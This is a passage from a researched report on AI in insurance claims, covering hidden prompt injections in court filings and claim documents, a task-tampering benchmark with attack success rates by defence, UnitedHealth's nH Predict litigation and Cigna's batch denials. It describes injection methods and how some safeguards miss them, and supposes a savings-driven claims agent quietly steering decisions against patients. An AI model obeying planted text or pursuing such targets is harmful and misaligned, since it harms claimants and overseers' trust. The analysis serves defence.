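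*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the August 6 decision at length. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text affected no ruling. Spader imposed a sanction anyway, because "the wrong lies in the attempt". He compared the text to a private message to the judge, which the other side can neither see nor answer. He took the hiding as evidence of a bad purpose, since Elliott could have addressed AI readers in visible words. Elliott must now file on paper, in person, but his lawsuit continues.

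Spader also noticed that Connecticut's new rule on AI requires people to verify an AI tool's output but doesn't address tampering with its input. An insurer that reviews its agent's decisions but not the documents behind them leaves the same gap.

In *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, Lee and Wood (2026) describe two cases of text hidden in documents that an AI tool would read. In Brazil, two lawyers hid an instruction to a labour court's AI system, which flagged the passage before the model processed it. The court fined them 10 percent of the amount in dispute, about $16,000. Security researchers also hid text in a document and gave it to Vincent, a legal research assistant. A fake login page then appeared over the chat window, designed to send the user's password to an attacker. The company behind Vincent has since fixed the flaw. Lee and Wood conclude that the danger depends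 on whether anything inspects a document before the model reads it, and on what the tool can do afterwards.

### Why a claim file invites the same attempt

Some claims agents can then trigger payments in many cases, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Now Running the Back Office at Insurance Giants*. Many of the documents they read come from claimants, who want a particular result. Elliott's opponent also had lawyers who had good reason to examine his motion. Nobody has that role in a claim for a burst pipe, and if the agent pays within minutes, no person may ever open the file.

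Someone other than the policyholder could also write such text, and it could hurt the policyholder. When two drivers blame each other for a crash, the other driver's statement goes into the file too. An instruction hidden in that statement might lead the agent to blame the policyholder, who may never see the statement.

There appears to be no publicly documented attack of this kind on an insurer's claims agent, and the known attempts come from other fields. Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* describes 17 papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give praise, and the law firm Alston & Bird reports that job applicants routinely hide commands in their résumés. The lack of insurance cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attempt would look like an ordinary payment and an insurer that caught one would have little reason to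 publicise it.

### Hidden instructions, false rules and ordinary lies

Indirect prompt injection is text placed in material that an agent reads, such as a submitted document, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the tool. The indirect kind works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the document as one stream of text. Bush and Gray (2026) explain in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that nothing reliably makes the model treat the document only as information.

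A document can also mislead an agent without instructing it to do anything. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online marketplace's agent settling a dispute over a damaged item. The platform's order record authorises a refund of $899.99. The buyer's evidence falsely states that policy adds a $175 repair cost, which would raise the refund to $1,074.99. This statement looks like information the agent should consider.

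Zhang and colleagues at Amazon therefore ask who has the authority to settle the point. The agent's task bases the amount on the order record, so the buyer's document has no authority to change it. They count any attempt by a source to exceed its authority as indirect prompt injection, a broader definition than usual. They exclude lies about matters on which the liar is the proper source. If the task is only to record why the buyer wants a refund, a false story about damage is misinformation, and detecting it requires independent evidence.

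The homeowner's file could contain a hidden line instructing the agent to approve the claim, a cover letter stating that the policy has no deductible, and a list of losses that includes a cabinet that never existed. The insurer can catch the false statement about the deductible by checking its own policy record, but that record can't show whether the cabinet existed.

Hidden instructions are also stronger evidence of dishonesty than false statements about a policy, because people rarely write them by accident. Many honest people misunderstand their own policy, and a homeowner may sincerely believe that it pays the full replacement cost at once. An agent should ignore the mistake without treating it as a sign of fraud.

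### Ninety cases of tampering

Zhang and colleagues define task tampering as corrupting the task an agent is already doing rather than giving it a new one. Their benchmark has 90 cases in three simulated settings: a company's internal assistant, an open-source software project and a marketplace. In each case, the agent has an ordinary task, an outsider controls a document the agent must read, and the task specifies which record or procedure settles the disputed point. The outsider knows roughly how the organisation works but not the exact task or the organisation's private records.

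Each case has one harmful result, such as the inflated refund. The researchers wrote up to three attacks for each of six ways to cause it, which gave 1,343 attacks, plus 90 that combined several ways. The table shows the average success rate of each kind across five models. The last column shows the rates when a defence called an isolator used a language model to find and remove suspicious text before the agent read it.

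| What the text misleads the agent about | In the refund case | No defence | With isolator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its goal | The higher refund is the result to pursue | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule that applies | Policy adds a repair cost | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | A lower refund will lead to a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available options | The system can't process a lower refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
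| The meaning of a figure | The recorded amount leaves out repairs | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current facts | The authorised refund is the higher sum | 18.6% | 12.1% |
| Several of these at once | A mixture | 21.8% | 14.0% |

The isolator works well against attacks on the goal, which are the closest to what Elliott tried. In the two models the researchers studied most closely, it completely removed 78 to 85 percent of these attacks, but only 26 to 34 percent of attacks on facts or on the meaning of a figure, because those read like ordinary data. Testing an agent only with blunt commands would therefore show an insurer the 2.4 percent figure but not the 12.1 percent figure.

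The next table gives the success rate of all attacks by model and defence, in percent. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Defence | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GLM-5 | Average | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 17.4 | 20.6 | 11.1 | 12.9 | 17.0 | 95.3 |
| Marking documents as data (Spotlighting) | 22.1 | 17.5 | 18.6 | 8.1 | 11.8 | 15.6 | 98.7 |
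| Repeating the task (Sandwich) | 16.6 | 10.3 | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.8 | 10.4 | 98.5 |
| Removing suspicious text (DRIFT's isolator) | 7.8 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 98.0 |
| Isolator plus a fixed plan (full DRIFT) | 7.2 | 6.1 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 88.9 |
| Limits on tool use (Progent) | 24.8 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 9.8 | 12.6 | 15.4 | 74.9 |
| Tracking where values come from (CaMeL) | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 13.3 |
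| Requiring evidence for each action (ARGUS) | 14.5 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 78.9 |

All five models are older than the best ones available in December 2026, and newer models may resist better. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* describes giving Elliott's motion to ChatGPT, which ruled against him and, when asked, said it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reports that lawyers ran similar tests and found that some models detected the hidden text and others did not. But these tests used hidden commands, which models are best at detecting. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly resisted an attack on its goal, it flagged the manipulation 69 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent across all kinds of attack.

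In about 99 percent of the cases where GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly resisted, the model cited the source that its task had named as decisive. Insurers can apply this by telling the agent which record determines the deductible, the limit and the dates of cover. The benchmark may therefore overstate how well agents resist when their instructions leave this unclear.

### Treating documents as data

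Guidewire's *Securing a Claim Summarization Agent* advises insurers that build agents on the company's software. It treats claim-summarising agents as the riskiest type on the platform because they read letters, medical reports and uploads from outsiders. It recommends wrapping each document in markers and telling the model to treat everything between them as information, never as instructions. Separate code searches the documents for phrases typical of prompt injections.

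The sample list of phrases would not have matched Elliott's hidden text, and Guidewire warns that such lists catch only phrasings already known. Markers that label documents as data work only if the model follows them, and in the benchmark they lowered the average attack success rate only from 17.0 to 15.6 percent. Repeating the task after every tool result lowered it to 10.4 percent without reducing the number of tasks completed, so adding it has little downside.

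An insurer can also limit the agent to text that a person would see. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* explains that the company's legal assistant uses character recognition to read only a document's visible text, so white type on a white page never reaches the model. Harris Beach Murtha and Bush and Gray both warn that character recognition can still pick up text that people can't see. The accounts probably differ because pure white type on a white page leaves nothing to recognise in an image, while very pale grey type might still be picked up, and because some tools read the text stored in the PDF instead of the image. None of these measures protects against false statements in visible text.

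Hidden text alone does not prove an attack. Many scanners add an invisible text layer to make the document searchable, and software for blind readers relies on similar layers. A homeowner who scans a plumber's invoice may therefore submit hidden text without knowing it. A fair check would compare the hidden words with the visible ones, because a search layer, unlike an injected instruction, repeats what is on the page.

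In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) suggests how to record such clean-up when AI helps judge grant applications. The proposed system stores a digital fingerprint of the original file, removes what a human reader could not see, and lists anything suspicious in a report for auditors. An insurer could use the same kind of record to show that a claimant had planted text, and a claimant could use it to find out whether the clean-up had deleted something that supported the claim.

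### Limiting what a false statement can change

A stricter design splits the work between two components. One reads the documents and may return only fixed fields, such as the invoice date, the total and a cause of loss from a short list. The other decides the claim using those fields and never sees the documents. A command to approve the claim therefore can't reach the deciding component, although it could still lead the reading component to enter a wrong total. The design also excludes useful context. If the homeowner turned the heating off because a technician said the boiler was dangerous, that explanation may not fit any field, and Mo and colleagues built their warranty system to stop losing such details.

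Guidewire recommends a milder version for summaries, in which the model must name the source field in the insurer's data for each factual statement, such as a premium or the status of cover. The insurer checks each statement against that data before anyone reads the summary. This works only for facts the insurer has on record.

Software can also track the source of each value through to the payment. For the $13,000 payment on the burst pipe, it could accept the $1,000 deductible only from the policy record. A letter stating that the insurer had waived the deductible would then not affect the payment, however convincing it was. CaMeL enforces rules of this kind and cut successful attacks to 1.3 percent. But the agents using it completed only 13.3 percent of their ordinary tasks, because it left them able to do very little.

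An insurer that accepted values only from its own records would have much the same problem, since nearly every loss amount originally comes from the claimant or a contractor. A workable rule would accept the $18,000 estimate, label it unconfirmed, and cap how much the agent may pay on unconfirmed figures. Above the cap, the insurer would confirm the decisive facts outside the claimant's file, for example by calling the contractor. It should look up the phone number itself, because a forger chooses the number on a forged estimate. The call won't expose padding by a real contractor, who will confirm the estimate.

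Bush and Gray argue that companies should assume some injections will succeed and limit what the agent can do, because no technique inside the model reliably stops them all. For claims, the component that reads documents should have no access to the payment system. A small conventional program can receive the extracted fields, calculate the amount owed, check it against the limit, and pay it into the account already on file. Hidden text then can't redirect the money to a new account. The program will still overpay if the estimate it receives is false.

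Permissions also have to be specific to be useful. Progent and the full version of DRIFT check the actions an agent tries to take, but in the two models studied closely they blocked at most 9.7 percent of harmful actions. An inflated refund uses the same tool as a correct one, so a rule that lets the agent issue refunds allows both. The permission needs to cover the amount, the payee and where each came from.

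In Guidewire's sample design, a person must approve any settlement, and any other action on a claim if the estimated exposure (what the claim might cost the insurer) is above a set sum. Text that persuades the agent to recommend a payment therefore has to persuade a person too. However, the model itself produces both the recommended action and the estimated exposure, which determine whether approval is needed. If it recommends closing a claim with no action and estimates a low exposure, the sample code closes the claim without human approval.

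That is the reverse of the approach at Allianz and Suncorp, where people check refusals. It is also hard to reconcile with Guidewire's own checklist, which calls for human approval of any action that could affect a policyholder who has not explicitly requested it. The sample code sets a warning flag when it detects a likely injection, but the approval rule does not use it. An insurer that copies the design should send both flagged files and closures to a person.

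### When the claimant sends an agent

Guardian Life's technology chief warned in October 2026 that AI agents were already calling insurers (Insurance Business, *AI agents are already calling insurers, warns Guardian Life tech chief*, 2026). Hinton (2026), in *Thirty Seconds Of Your Voice Could Cancel Your Policy*, describes agents that shop for cover and switch policies for a customer, which is still some way from arguing over a claim. Insurers are also automating their side of the calls. Dina (2026), in *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents*, reports that Guardian's new agents will also handle payments and claim checks. A patient's agent could soon ask Guardian's agent why the plan did not pay for a filling.

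The insurer first has to know whom the caller represents. *When An AI Agent Calls Your Insurer, Who Sent It?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that at least five large American banks block outside agents from customer accounts. Jamie Cuffe, whose company Pace sells AI agents, told Hinton that brokers and relatives have long called insurers on someone else's behalf. Cuffe thinks the insurer needs to check who sent the agent and what it may do. A policy number doesn't establish either, and criminals can clone a customer's voice. In a claim, the riskiest requests are probably to change the bank account and to accept a final settlement. The insurer could confirm both with the policyholder, using contact details it already holds.

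Blocking agents altogether would hurt claimants who struggle to present their own case. Judge Spader sanctioned Elliott but praised AI for helping people organise their thoughts and write something a court can read when they cannot afford a lawyer. An agent could similarly help a homeowner who would otherwise describe a burst pipe as a "leak".

In a negotiation, each side's agent reads the other's messages, so either side can try to sway the other. The claimant's agent might invent a policy rule. The insurer's agent might falsely describe an offer as the most the policy allows, and the claimant's agent can check that only against the policy wording because it can't see the insurer's file. Some false statements will be honest mistakes by a model that misread the policy. Looking up the disputed term in the policy deals with both lies and mistakes without accusing the claimant of anything.

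Software can also keep asking long after a person would give up. Suppose each message independently has a 1 percent chance of persuading the insurer's agent to raise its offer without justification. After 100 messages, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The insurer can prevent this by setting the highest permitted offer in a separate program that the negotiating agent can't change. An honest claimant with new evidence then needs a way to get that limit raised outside the negotiation with the agent.

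## UnitedHealth's nH Predict and the incentive to deny claims

An insurer can also influence claim decisions through the goals it sets for its staff and software. In November 2023, the families of two elderly patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, alleging that it used software called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing care the patients still needed. The lawsuit has revealed an unusual amount of detail about how the software's forecasts might affect decisions that officially only doctors make.

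### A forecast of when a patient will leave

Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans and some disabled people, lets members get their benefits through private plans called Medicare Advantage. About 33 million people had one in 2024. The government pays the insurer a set monthly amount for each member, however much care that member uses, so every extra day of care reduces what the insurer keeps. A nursing facility paid by the day has the opposite incentive. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) points out that Congress expected private plans to control costs partly by reviewing whether care is necessary.

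The lawsuit concerns skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. Medicare covers care in these facilities only while the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can't practically get it anywhere else. A patient who could manage at home with visits from a physiotherapist no longer qualifies. Doctors can reasonably disagree about when a frail 90-year-old reaches that point.

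nH Predict draws on a database of about six million patients, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. It estimates how long a new patient will stay, how much function they will regain, how likely they are to return to hospital and how much help they will need at home. A company called naviHealth runs it. naviHealth began reviewing care after hospital stays for UnitedHealth in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020.

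An estimate of 17 days describes how long similar patients stayed. If it is a median, half of them stayed longer, many for good reasons. The estimate can help a family plan for a wheelchair ramp, but it is weak evidence that a particular patient no longer needs care on day 18.

### Two accounts of who decides

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. naviHealth's care coordinators, about 2,000 nurses, physiotherapists and other licensed professionals, may approve care but not deny it. A coordinator who can't tell whether care is necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. Allianz and Suncorp have a similar rule, except that software makes the first decision there instead of a coordinator.

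The families say that UnitedHealth promised this kind of review and then replaced it with nH Predict. Gene Lokken, whose estate gives the case its name, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, writes that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. The family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits that the company stopped covering his care and that someone appealed for him, but denies almost all of the complaint's allegations about the software.

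nH Predict could affect denials even if UnitedHealth's account is entirely accurate. Coordinators use it to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs to be in the facility. At each review, the coordinator either approves more days or refers the case to a physician who can end the coverage. A patient with a short forecast may therefore face that decision sooner. The physician may never look at the forecast, yet it helped determine which cases arrived and when. UnitedHealth replies that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgment.

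How freely staff can depart from the algorithm's projections depends on how the company judges their work. The news site STAT reported that internal documents set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected. Potter adds that staff who missed this target risked discipline. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* reports that UnitedHealth has called the tool merely "a guide". Both accounts could be true, since a guide becomes harder to ignore when staff have a target tied to it.

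### What the Senate's figures can show

In October 2024, the majority staff of a Senate investigations subcommittee reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities alone, the rate rose ninefold between 2019 and 2022, from a low starting point. The timing fits the families' account, but the software wasn't the only change in 2019. naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, and stricter reviewers could have raised the denial rate even without the software's forecasts. Some insurers also relaxed their approval requirements early in the pandemic, so 2020 may be a poor baseline.

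The Senate counted requests for prior authorization, but the dispute over nH Predict mainly concerns patients who are already in a facility. UnitedHealth says its medical directors never relied on nH Predict to refuse prior authorization. It also says coordinators have not used it in those reviews since May 2023, which suggests that they did before then.

### What remains of the lawsuit

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. He let two proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts. UnitedHealth's policy documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the central question is whether they did. A ruling for the families would establish that UnitedHealth broke that promise, but not that Gene Lokken or anyone else needed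 another week in the facility.

The families then asked for documents in seven categories. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota decided the dispute on March 9, 2026 (*Order*, 2026).

| Subject | What UnitedHealth must hand over | What the judge refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claims policies | Policies and staff training for nursing-facility claims since January 2017, and any analysis of nH Predict | Documents on other kinds of facility, where UnitedHealth showed it does not use the tool |
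| Development of nH Predict | Its purpose, design, approval and expected benefits, and who built it | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Purchase of naviHealth | Documents on buying it to handle these claims, and projected savings | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Documents from government investigations of nH Predict and other AI used on these claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms and AI tools |
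| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
| AI Review Board | The internal board's documents on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| People involved in denials | Staff who helped decide to end coverage for 300 patients, and everyone who trained staff to use nH Predict | Names for the whole proposed class, which would run to thousands of employees |

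UnitedHealth had argued that seeking profit is normal business and can't prove bad faith. Elkins agreed that its general finances were irrelevant but ordered it to disclose the savings it expected on these claims. A projection based on shorter stays would show what managers expected the purchase to achieve, though it would not prove that any denial was wrong. The staff records could show whether anyone was penalized for keeping patients longer than forecast. The review board's documents should show whether it examined how accurate nH Predict was without ever looking at how staff used it.

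Without the source code and data, the families cannot test whether the forecasts are systematically too short, but their case doesn't depend on that. Even if the forecasts were perfectly accurate, UnitedHealth would break its promise if it used them in place of a physician to decide claims.

More recently, the families have argued in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their plans because they did not get the review they had paid for. In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally won't award damages for a price that a regulator approved. UnitedHealth Group stresses in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion* (2026) that regulators must approve Medicare Advantage rates. The families cite a 2023 ruling by the same court that the doctrine did not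 protect an insurer whose practice the regulator had never been told about.

Elkins allowed the new defence on September 1 and gave the families until October 14 to disclose their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). The defence matters because every member of a class could share the loss from an overpaid premium. If the defence succeeds, the families can still seek compensation for the broken contract, but that loss probably differs from patient to patient. In September, the court had not certified a class, so the case still formally concerned only the named patients. Humana faces a similar lawsuit over nH Predict, and Cigna faces one over PxDx.

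### Why about 90 percent of denials stand

Potter explains that the "90 percent error rate" often quoted for nH Predict is an overturn rate. The complaint alleges that about 90 percent of appeals succeeded but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The error rate could then be anywhere from 0.18 percent, if all the unappealed denials were correct, to 99.98 percent, if they were all wrong. The true rate can't be estimated from the reversals because patients who appeal are not a random sample. They are more likely to have a strong case, a helpful doctor or a persistent relative.

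KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives much firmer numbers for Medicare Advantage as a whole. KFF, a health policy research group, found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The share of all denials that insurers reversed was therefore

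0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 9.3 percent.

About 91 percent of denials stood. About 3.6 million were never appealed, and of those that were, insurers upheld about 90,000 and reversed roughly 380,000.

If appeals were always decided correctly and 20 percent of the denials were wrong, the KFF figures would mean that 46 percent of wrongly denied patients appealed, compared with only 3 percent of correctly denied ones. If 60 percent of the denials were wrong instead, the appeal rates would be about 15 and 6 percent. Both patterns are plausible, so the figures could describe an insurer that is usually right or one that is usually wrong. As KFF notes, reversals also include requests that the insurer had reason to deny at first because the doctor left out a document.

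For 2025, insurers had to post their own prior authorization figures for the first time. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* analyses the figures from the largest insurers, and Word & Brown's *Insurer Prior Authorization Denial Rates Top 18%* (2026) summarises the results.

| Type of plan, 2025 | Requests denied | Appealed denials reversed |
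|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | about 67% |
| Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) | 14% | 47% |
| Marketplace plans (which individuals buy under the Affordable Care Act) | 18% | 32% |

If Medicare Advantage members appealed as often in 2025 as in 2024, about 92 percent of denials stood. The rise in the denial rate from 7.7 to 12 percent may not be real, since the 2025 figure covers only standard requests to the largest insurers. The low overturn rate for marketplace plans may reflect weaker appeals rather than more accurate decisions. Insurers don't have to give reasons for denials or break the figures down by type of care, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Payers ranked by prior authorization denial rates*. The figures therefore don't show the denial rate for nursing care, which KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute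 Care* finds is much higher than the rate for care in general.

Healthcare Dive reported that UnitedHealth had the highest Medicare Advantage denial rate in 2025, at 17 percent. Its rate was also the highest in 2024, at 12.8 percent, but it required approval less often than most insurers. It received 1.0 requests per member that year, compared with 2.2 at Humana, which denied 5.8 percent, and 3.0 at Elevance, which denied 4.2 percent. Multiplying requests per member by the denial rate gives about 13 denials per 100 members at all three companies. An insurer that stops requiring approval for routine care will have a higher denial rate even if it refuses no more treatment than before.

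### What a wrongful denial saves

Suppose 100 patients each have a valid claim to ten more days in a nursing facility, at $500 a day. Paying every claim would cost the insurer $500,000. If it denies them all and later reverses 9.3 percent of the denials, it pays about $46,500. The true saving would be smaller, partly because people with valid claims probably appeal more often than average. Reviews and appeals also cost money, and a patient who goes home too early may return to hospital at the insurer's expense. If ten of the 100 did so, at $15,000 each, the insurer would lose another $150,000 but still be about $300,000 better off.

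This incentive can affect decisions even if no manager orders a wrongful denial. Coordinators reportedly had a target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the forecast. For a patient with a 17-day forecast, 1 percent is about four hours, so the target presumably applies to an average over many patients. A coordinator with 40 such patients has 680 forecast days and a margin of less than seven days. If one patient needs to stay ten days longer than forecast, the coordinator misses the target unless other patients leave earlier than forecast.

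The coordinator can't deny care, but can schedule reviews sooner and refer more of the doubtful cases to a medical director, and each of those steps is easy to defend. Read literally, the target also discourages stays that are too short, but the insurer has little financial reason to enforce that part.

Past decisions can pass on the same pressure. A model trained on earlier stays may treat the day an insurer stopped paying as the day the patient was ready to leave. If an insurer retrained its forecast every year on its latest patients, and staff kept stays 1 percent below the forecast, a 20-day forecast would shrink to about 18 days after ten years, even though nobody had decided that patients needed less care. The forecast could also be too long if nursing facilities had kept past patients longer than necessary. A claims agent that learns from an insurer's old files has the same problem.

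An agent with a savings goal could go further than the coordinator because it can try many small steps on every file. It might ask for one more document, choose the earlier review date or interpret an ambiguous note against the patient. A manager who tells an agent to cut the cost of nursing stays by 5 percent can benefit from wrongdoing without asking for it, as participants could in Köbis and colleagues' delegation experiments.

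### Medicare's own experiment with pay by savings

The American government has built this incentive into one of its own programmes. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, requires approval for few services. On January 1, 2026, Medicare launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. WISeR requires approval for services that Medicare considers prone to fraud or overuse, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds, nerve stimulators and some treatments for joint and back pain. Technology companies use AI to help review the requests, and Medicare pays them a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. Only a clinician can refuse a request.

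If a company's share is 10 percent and a service costs $5,000, the company earns $500 for a refusal and nothing for an approval. A wrongful refusal with a 10 percent chance of reversal still earns it $450 on average. To make wrongful refusals unprofitable, Medicare would have to take back the fee and add a penalty of more than $4,500 for every reversal. Unlike a Medicare Advantage insurer, the company doesn't pay the hospital bill if a patient gets worse without treatment.

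The case for WISeR is that unnecessary care is also expensive. KFF reports that an earlier programme, which required approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips, saved Medicare about $650 million over four years, which taxpayers and members would otherwise have paid. A high refusal rate alone is also poor evidence of a profit motive. Traditional Medicare has no shareholders to profit from refusals, yet it refused 22.9 percent of the requests it reviewed in 2024, about three times the Medicare Advantage rate. A high rate is expected there because it reviews only a short list of services chosen for their history of overuse.

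Medicare could weaken the incentive to deny claims by paying a fixed fee per review, but then a company would earn the most by approving everything quickly. Medicare could instead have independent clinicians re-examine a random sample of decisions, including ones patients hadn't appealed, and cut the company's pay for both wrongful denials and wrongful approvals.

### When the administrator gains by paying

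Some of UnitedHealth's largest customers accuse it of approving claims too readily. In October 2026, Kraft Heinz, Whirlpool, Ralph Lauren, W.W. Grainger, Aramark and Sterling Jewelers sued it (Goforth, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, others sue UnitedHealth for alleged improper handling of claims*). These employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hired UnitedHealth to administer them. They allege that it routinely approved false and inflated claims with their money while collecting undisclosed fees (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*).

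An administrator can profit from a wrongful payment in several ways. SFOF (2025), a group of American state financial officers, lists practices that have led to lawsuits against administrators in general. In one, the administrator deliberately overpays a claim from the employer's funds, recovers the money later and keeps part of it. If it recovers a $10,000 overpayment and keeps 30 percent, it earns $3,000, whereas refusing the claim would have earned it nothing. In another, it overpays a hospital from an employer's plan and then underpays the same hospital by that amount under a plan it insures itself.

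A union health fund sued UnitedHealth's pharmacy business, OptumRx, over alleged overpayments on more than 3,600 claims for weight-loss drugs, which cost the fund over $4.3 million. The fund's plan excluded obesity treatment with one narrow exception, according to Bloomberg Law's *OptumRx Weight-Loss Drug Claim Approvals Drive New Lawsuit* (2025). The claims averaged roughly $1,200 each, small enough to pass unnoticed, and the patients had no reason to complain about approvals.

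All these suits rest on allegations so far. If the allegations are true, the same company denied too much where it kept the savings and paid too much where its customers bore the cost. A claims agent could make both kinds of error if it served both kinds of plan with different targets. An employer hiring an administrator would want to know what the agent is instructed to aim for, as well as how accurately it reads a policy. Overpayment can also hurt workers, because their employer may raise their contributions or cut their cover.

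### Appeals that AI writes

An insurer profits less from wrongful denials if more patients appeal. Services such as Fight Health Insurance now use language models to draft appeal letters from a denial notice and the patient's records. This removes much of the work that stops people from appealing, and it helps patients the most when they don't have a lawyer, a persistent relative or a doctor with time to help.

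Suppose such tools raised the appeal rate from 11.5 to 40 percent, and the success rate of appeals fell from 81 to 60 percent because more people with weak cases appealed. Insurers would then reverse 24 percent of all denials instead of 9 percent. An insurer could present the lower success rate as proof of better decisions even though its decisions had not changed. The share of all denials that are reversed is harder to misread, and regulators could ask insurers to publish it.

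Easier appeals also have drawbacks. A language model can write a persuasive letter for treatment the patient doesn't need, or cite a medical study that doesn't exist, and clinicians have to spend time checking such letters. Insurers may use agents to read the extra letters, which would bring back the problem of text written to sway a machine. The tools could do more good before a claim is denied. If software alerts a doctor that a request lacks a therapist's assessment, the patient may get the care without an appeal.

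## Human review in name only

UnitedHealth's defence depends on a physician having made every denial, but how much that protects patients depends on what the physician does before signing. Two older systems show how little human review can involve. At Cigna, another large American health insurer, doctors signed denials that a computer had prepared, reportedly spending about a second on each. In Michigan, the state unemployment agency used a computer to accuse people of fraud, usually without anyone looking at the case.

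### Denials in batches at Cigna

Cigna once paid many small claims without reviewing them. Former executives told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that refusing a claim on medical grounds could cost a few hundred dollars because a nurse screened it and a doctor reviewed it.

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", changed that. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna hired to find savings, had his team list which illnesses justified which tests and procedures. Cigna pays a claim automatically if the codes on the bill match the list. Otherwise, the claim goes to one of its medical directors, who can sign the denial.

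In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Reviewing each one for five minutes would have taken her about five years of full-time work.

She also signed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, whose doctor had ordered it because of persistent bone pain. The test found a deficiency. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer reversed the denial seven months after the test.

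Cigna says that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that it never prevents care because the review comes after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't give another. It says its medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its answer to the PxDx lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that the tool is an "algorithm".

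PxDx may well speed up some payments, but it could not have done so for a nerve test that Cigna considered adding to the list in 2014, because Cigna was already paying every claim for that test without review. In a presentation, the company estimated that adding the test would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. An ordinary review cost more than that, so the change would save money only if Cigna denied the claims without one.

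Muney defends the list as a way to refuse care that patients don't need, which keeps costs down for everyone. A fixed list also treats similar bills alike. A doctor may be able to confirm in one second that two codes don't match, but can't find out in that time whether the patient had a good reason for the test, which is what the doctor is there to determine.

Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. It expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal, so a doctor who worked too fast would rarely hear about a mistake. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes similar pressure in other reviews. Debby Day, a former medical director, found files with the wrong name, body part or disease. In one, a nurse had listed the mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation.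 Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. She says her bosses told her to work faster and put her on a performance plan.

### What is left of Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

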